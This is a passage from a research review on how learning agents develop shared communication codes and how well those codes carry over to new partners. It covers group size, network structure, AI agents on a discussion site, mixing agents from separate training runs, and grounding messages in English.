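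How often agents played the other group helps explain why the majority's code won. In this experiment, half of the games were between groups. With groups of ten and three, an agent in the small group would play about 89 per cent of its games with the large group, while an agent in the large group would play only about 35 per cent of its games with the small one. The small group therefore had far more to gain by changing its code.

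When the groups were equal or nearly equal in size, the agents ended up with a new code. Each old code worked with it better than chance, but not perfectly. Graesser and colleagues compare the new code to a creole, a language that develops from contact between other languages. They also report that it was simpler, meaning that agents chose their messages with less randomness. Longer training alone might explain why this randomness fell after every contact, so the better evidence is that it fell further when the groups were balanced.

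### Chains, rings and hubs

With more than two groups, the pattern of contact between them can preserve differences in their codes. Graesser and colleagues connected five groups of five agents in a chain, each in contact only with its neighbours. Agents understood neighbouring groups almost as well as their own, but success fell quickly with distance, and the groups at the two ends could only guess at each other's signals. When every group had contact with every other, all the groups understood one another well.

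When the researchers doubled the middle group of the chain to ten agents, the three central groups grew closer, but the groups furthest apart understood each other less well than before.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues found similar gradual change among 15 individual agents in a ring, provided that each agent also trained with itself. Without that training, an agent's messages could be more like a non-neighbour's than its direct partner's. One would expect this if two codes alternate around the ring and the alternation breaks at only one of the 15 links, as in the earlier example of eleven agents.

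Kim and Oh (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Varying Group Sizes and Connectivities*, reported that larger groups agree less on a code. Half of their agents could see only colours and the other half only shapes, and one agent from each half had to combine what they saw to find one object among ten. As the groups grew to hundreds of agents, messages for the same observation became less alike, but success did not drop.

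Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues, whose agents did not become less alike in larger groups, suggest that Kim and Oh's result may come from one-way communication and centralised training. Centralised training is a plausible cause, since error signals passed from listener to speaker during training, but Kim and Oh's agents could both send and receive. A more likely reason is that colour agents communicated only with shape agents, so no agent had to read a message from its own kind. The agents also had plenty of messages to choose from, since even the more limited channel, with ten binary digits, allowed 1,024.

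In Kim and Oh's plots, messages from small groups clustered by sender, while those from large groups clustered by what they were about. The larger groups were less uniform on average, but their members' idiolects were harder to tell apart.

When agents could communicate only with those nearby, local dialects formed. Kim and Oh also searched for the most useful links. A network with 81 per cent fewer links than a fully connected one lost only about 6 per cent of its success, while a network with the same number of random links lost over 40 per cent. The best networks had a few hubs connected to many other agents. A hub could plausibly spread a common code, because it and many other agents have to understand each other, but the result is about success, not agreement on a code.

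### Agents that already share a language

Agents built on large language models already share a language, so they don't have to discover what words mean, but they may still have to settle on one of several suitable words. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, cite a 2025 study by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which populations of such agents formed conventions through repeated interactions, without central control.

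Li and colleagues looked for a similar process outside the laboratory, studying Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, over 100 days from January to May 2026. About 179,000 agents posted there in thousands of topical forums. The researchers selected 42 forums and used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, which they used to measure how similar the posts in a forum were each week.

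Posts became more alike in 23 of the 42 forums, and the trend was statistically significant in 12. In another eight, posts became significantly less alike. Across the whole site, posts grew more varied, and the vocabularies of different forums diverged.

A forum can settle on one code because its agents adapt to one another, but it can also do so without any agent changing, through turnover in its membership. If five of ten agents use one word for something and the other five use another, two agents chosen at random will use the same word 44 per cent of the time. Replacing three agents from one half with newcomers who use the other word raises the figure to 64 per cent.

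Li and colleagues found more evidence that forums converged through changing membership than through agents adapting their posts. Among agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks, posts did not grow significantly more alike in any of the forums that had converged overall. Newcomers' first posts were already more similar to the forum they had chosen than to a randomly chosen one, with average similarities of 0.47 and 0.34. Agents whose posts were typical of their forum also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks on average compared with 3.4.

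Li and colleagues also found that forums with more newcomers converged more slowly. This fits less well with the idea that convergence comes from newcomers replacing agents that don't fit, since more newcomers should then arguably speed it up. They suggest that a stable core of members helps a forum develop its own style. Some forums may also have narrowed their topics. When the researchers compared only posts on similar topics within a forum, 103 of 170 trends were positive, but only 27 were significant.

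The findings may not apply to agents that learn from one another. According to Li and colleagues, Moltbook agents do not appear to have a lasting memory of their past, and they act mainly on fixed instructions and the discussion in front of them. They therefore had little means of adapting. Similar posts also don't show that agents use the same word for the same thing. Testing that would require giving different agents the same thing to describe.

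## Does agreement inside a group help with new partners?

The answer depends on whether the new partner has time to learn the group's code. A newcomer can learn it before having to coordinate, by playing with the members or studying records of their exchanges, while a stranger already has its own code and must succeed at the first meeting.

Agreement should help newcomers because they then have one code to learn instead of one for each member. Earlier experiments fit this argument. A third agent could not coordinate fully with two agents that had opposite codes. New listeners learned faster in groups whose members agreed more, although those groups also used fewer symbols.

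Having fewer codes to learn doesn't help a stranger, which has no time to learn even one. Agreement inside groups would help strangers only if whatever makes the members of one group signal alike also pushes separate groups towards the same code.

### Teams assembled from separate training runs

Lo and colleagues tested this by combining agents from separate training runs. A Predator-Prey team had two predators from each of two runs, and a Find-Goal team had two robots from one run and one from another. The table covers teams whose agents all trained with the same method. It lists the methods by how symmetric their messages were, from most to least, with the last two about equal.

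| Method | Predator-Prey (reward, higher is better) | Find-Goal (steps, fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CACL | −17.2 | 469 |
| Autoencoding | −37.9 | 480 |
| DIAL | −22.9 | 476 |
| Positive listening | −27.1 | 492 |

CACL did best on both tasks, and Lo and colleagues take this as a sign that its codes are more robust across training runs. But autoencoding, which had the second most symmetric messages, did worst in Predator-Prey. In Find-Goal, every method nearly failed with new partners, taking close to the maximum of 512 steps per episode. In the rerun by Abouelyazid and Hammad, CACL agents needed only about 175 steps with their training partners. CACL's lead over DIAL with new partners was seven steps, which is about one standard error if the published spreads are standard deviations over ten seeds.

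Four methods are too few to establish a trend. Two of them tie in symmetry, so 2 of the 24 possible rankings would match the order of symmetry perfectly. Chance alone would produce such a match one time in 12, and neither task produced one. Even a perfect match would be hard to interpret, because the methods also differ in what their messages convey. But one counterexample, autoencoding, is enough to show that more agreement inside a group doesn't guarantee more success with strangers. A weaker tendency might still hold across many methods.

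Lo and colleagues also combined agents trained with different methods. Their tables hardly support their description of the results as particularly bad. In Predator-Prey, the six mixed combinations averaged −27.7, against −26.2 for the four unmixed ones. In Find-Goal, the mixed teams were slightly faster on average (474 steps against 479), and the fastest combination, at 440 steps, paired autoencoding with positive listening. If training with the same method gave new partners more similar codes, it did not help them much.

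In Predator-Prey, a method could also score higher with strangers by making predators more cautious, even if nobody understood the messages. Predators that never attacked would lose only the small penalty for each time step, which totals 2 points over a full episode, or 8 if it applies to each of the four predators separately. All the teams of strangers did much worse than that, so they must have made many failed attacks. Scores for strangers trained without a channel would have been a useful comparison, but the tables don't include any.

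CACL's contrastive loss does not push separate runs toward the same code. The loss depends only on cosine similarities, which stay the same if every agent in a group reorders the four numbers in its messages in the same way. Any CACL code therefore has at least 24 versions with the same loss. Lo and colleagues calculated protocol symmetry only within groups. Calculating it between agents from different runs, with a shuffled baseline, could show whether separate runs converge on the same code anyway.

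### More than swapped labels

Chauhan and Bera ran a much larger test with their aerial observer and ground vehicle. They paired the observer from each of their 25 teams with the vehicle from every other team, which gave 600 ordered pairs. The success rate fell from 98.0 per cent with training partners to 14.4 per cent with new partners.

That is worse than the 24 per cent the hand-written controller achieved by driving to one sector without messages. The vehicle has no time to try a second sector, so it fails if its first choice is wrong.

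Success between strangers, at 14 per cent, is also lower than swapped labels would predict. If the teams differed only in which symbol meant which sector, strangers would drive to the right sector one time in four on average, and relabelling would restore full success. The best relabelling closed only 17 per cent of the gap, raising success to about 29 per cent, while the shuffled control reached about 22 per cent. Even with the best relabelling, strangers did little better than the controller that ignored the channel.

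The decoder results are consistent with this. Even after relabelling, a decoder fitted on one team's symbols predicted the right sector for other teams only 42 per cent of the time, still slightly worse than always guessing the most common sector.

A likely explanation is that the symbols carried steering information as well as the sector. For example, one observer might name the sector while another gives steering instructions. When the goal is in the east, the first sends the same symbol throughout, but the second sends "turn right" until the vehicle faces east and then "straight on", so no fixed dictionary can translate between them. A vehicle that expects steering instructions might interpret the constant symbol for "east" as "turn right" and drive in circles, which would explain why strangers often failed to reach any sector.

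Chauhan and Bera also prove that, under certain conditions, all optimal codes for a task are relabellings of one another, provided that the relabelling can depend on what both agents know. They think their experiment could not test this properly because some contexts had almost no data. The prediction may have failed for a simpler reason. The proof assumes that the channel is too narrow for the best possible performance, but the scripted sender succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time with the same four symbols. When a channel is wide enough, quite different codes can all be close to optimal.

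The result is strong evidence that good communication between training partners does not carry over to strangers. It is weaker evidence about agreement inside a group, because each team had only one sender. Members of Kim's large groups understood outsiders' sketches fairly well, which suggests that training with many partners can help agents communicate with strangers, at least when signals can resemble what they stand for.

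### Teaching the code at the start of an encounter

One remedy is to give strangers a little time to learn. In the game in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, a teacher and a student first see three observations one after another, and the teacher sends one of five symbols with each. Then only the teacher sees one of the three observations again and sends a symbol, and the student has to say which observation it was.

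Agents can do well in this game without using the teaching phase. Six agents each trained alone, playing both roles, and reached perfect success by memorising a fixed code. When paired with one another, they succeeded 39 per cent of the time, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

Randomising the channel during training prevented this. In one version, called channel permutation, the channel randomly renames the five symbols at the start of each episode and keeps the new names until the end. A memorised code then fails, so the student has to learn the meanings from the teaching phase. Success between strangers rose to 96 per cent.

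This method is a form of Other-Play, which randomises interchangeable symbols and so makes them useless when strangers exchange a single message. Here the randomisation helps, because the teaching phase gives each symbol a meaning before the agents need it. Teaching works only because both agents see the same observation while the teacher sends the symbol, so the method also relies on something both can perceive.

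In the other version, message mutation, the channel replaces some symbols sent during the teaching phase with random ones. The teacher has to notice which symbol the student received and use that one later. With a 30 per cent chance of replacement, strangers succeeded 98 per cent of the time, though this figure comes from only three agents. When the channel replaced every symbol, success fell to 49 per cent, because teachers gained nothing by sending different symbols for different observations.

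Under permutation, only the student learns to adapt, while the teacher can keep a fixed code. Under mutation, both learn to adapt, but the method is harder to apply to other tasks because it needed extra training signals to get the agents to use the teaching phase.

These results show that strangers don't need to share a code before they meet if they can establish one quickly. But three observations and five symbols allow only 60 one-to-one codes, and the teacher could demonstrate the whole code in three steps. In the grid search, a robot may see far too many different things to demonstrate a symbol for each one before the search begins, and its partners usually don't see what it sees.

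### Learning a code from recordings

A newcomer may also be able to learn without disturbing the group. In *Learning Translations*, Cope and McBurney (2024) gave a newcomer records of a team at work and had it replace one of the members. Each record contained what the speaker saw, the message it sent, what the listener saw, and what the listener then did.

The obvious method is imitation. The newcomer learns to send what the old member sent and to act as it acted. Cope and McBurney compared this with a method based on translation, which has three steps:

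1. The newcomer first trains in a simulator with partners of its own. It learns to do the task and develops a code in the process.
2. For each recorded message, it works out what it would have sent in the speaker's place. This gives a pair of messages, one from each code, for the same situation.
3. It trains one translator for sending and another for receiving. Both take its current observation into account as well as the message.

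The third step makes this translation more flexible than the relabelling in Chauhan and Bera's experiment, because a symbol's translation can depend on the situation. Separate translators for the two directions also allow for teams whose members have idiolects.

In the first task, three agents move around a 5-by-5 grid, and each knows roughly where another agent's goal is but not its own. With 100 recorded episodes, imitation and translation both did as well as the original team. When the records were limited to those in which the agent to be replaced was in the first two columns of the grid, imitation did much worse, while translation was unaffected.

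In the second task, the newcomer had to drive to one of eight goals that only its partner could see. Translation did better than imitation with few recordings but worse with many. In a version with a pit in the middle, however, imitation did much worse even with 1,000 recorded episodes. Skilled drivers avoid the pit, so the recordings contain few examples of driving near it for an imitator to copy after a small mistake. The translating newcomer, by contrast, had already learned to drive in the simulator.

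Cope and McBurney also tried the method with data from a person, who controlled both vehicles for 70 episodes. They treated each action as if the partner had ordered it, so the messages were instructions such as "accelerate". The researchers then drove towards hidden goals themselves, without knowing which agent was guiding them. Only the translating agent helped. The imitator was no more useful than an agent that sent random instructions.

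This is a good remedy for newcomers, but it needs records of what each speaker saw. An outsider can often record a team's messages and movements, but may not have this information. The study also doesn't show whether agreement inside the team makes its code easier to learn, because the agents in each team shared one network. A direct test would compare how many recordings a newcomer needs for teams with shared codes and for teams with idiolects.

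### Training with a changing set of partners

Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, argue that too much agreement during training can be a disadvantage. Agents in a fixed population start out different but adapt to one another until they all follow the same conventions. A learner that trains with them then encounters too little variety to prepare it for new partners.

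One method keeps adding new partners during training. In one game, a speaker describes a photograph in English and a listener picks it out of ten. A central listener trains with a store of up to 200 past speakers. This training aims to find settings from which the listener needs only a little practice to work with any one speaker. The newest speaker then trains with this listener and is added to the store. A central speaker trains with past listeners in the same way. Between rounds, the ordinary speakers and listeners also learn from 5,000 photographs with human captions, which keeps their messages close to English.

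Gupta and colleagues trained five central speakers and five central listeners in separate runs and tested all 25 combinations. They report that success "barely degrades" when the speaker and listener come from different runs. With an earlier method that used a fixed population, success varied widely between partners and was highest with partners from the same run. Speakers from the fixed population also produced recognisable English captions, so human language alone does not explain the difference.

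The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether changing partners would be enough without human language. All the runs learned from human captions, which gave their codes a common starting point. Another result suggests that this starting point matters. In a version with only 2,000 captions, agents that ignored the captions and trained by reward alone had the highest success with their training partners, but their messages had almost no overlap with human captions, so people could not have understood them.

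### Borrowing a human language

If designers on both sides choose the same human language, their agents don't have to arrive at a shared code by chance. *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024) introduces LangGround, which ties messages to recorded GPT-4 conversations, much as GLC does. A translation program then finds the recorded English sentence closest to each message.

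Li and colleagues tested the agents with a new partner by teaming two trained agents with one run by a language model. They used the easier version of Predator-Prey and the bomb-disposal task described earlier. Each entry in the table is the average number of steps needed over 24 episodes.

| Team | Predators with a wider view | Predators that see one cell | Bomb disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three LangGround agents | 4.3 | 10.9 | 22.0 |
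| Three language-model agents | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| Two LangGround agents and a language model | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Two agents with autoencoding and a language model | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Two silent agents and a language model | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

In both predator settings, LangGround agents worked better with the language model than agents with autoencoding did, but in bomb disposal they worked worse. Li and colleagues suggest that in bomb disposal, the harder task, training shapes messages more towards the team's immediate needs and less towards English. None of the three differences is much more than one and a half times its standard error, so the ranking could change with more episodes.

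In both kinds of team, agents shared most of their network, so teammates used largely the same code. The main difference was whether that code resembled English. Any advantage LangGround had with the stranger therefore came from its link to English, not from greater agreement within the team.

The two trained agents could also still understand each other. The language model could not understand autoencoded messages, yet the team with autoencoding finished bomb disposal 12 steps sooner than the team with silent agents. Most of that improvement must have come from communication between the two trained agents. A team with only one trained agent would be a stricter test of how well strangers communicate.

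The resemblance to English also depends on having examples for most situations. On a larger grid, Li and colleagues withheld the English examples for some situations and measured how closely the agents' messages in those situations resembled English. The similarity was 0.67 when the agents had examples for three-quarters of all situations, 0.30 for half, and 0.19 for a quarter.

In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) teach agents a small language directly instead of only moving their messages towards it. In Predator-Prey, the language names the part of the grid where an agent sees prey, such as "North" or "Center". A rule-based program writes the correct description of each observation, and agents learn to produce and interpret these descriptions. Each agent has its own network. The paper reports that these agents generalise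 better to new partners than agents that invent their own codes.

Agents that learned from the same program should understand each other even if they have never met, because they all learned the same code. The designers arranged this agreement between groups in advance, so it would not help with a partner whose designers chose another language. The program can also describe only what its authors expected to matter.

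GLC, a 2026 method by Du and colleagues, is designed to produce agreement both within a team and between teams. Its contrastive loss alone would let each team develop its own code, but its English examples give separate teams the same target.
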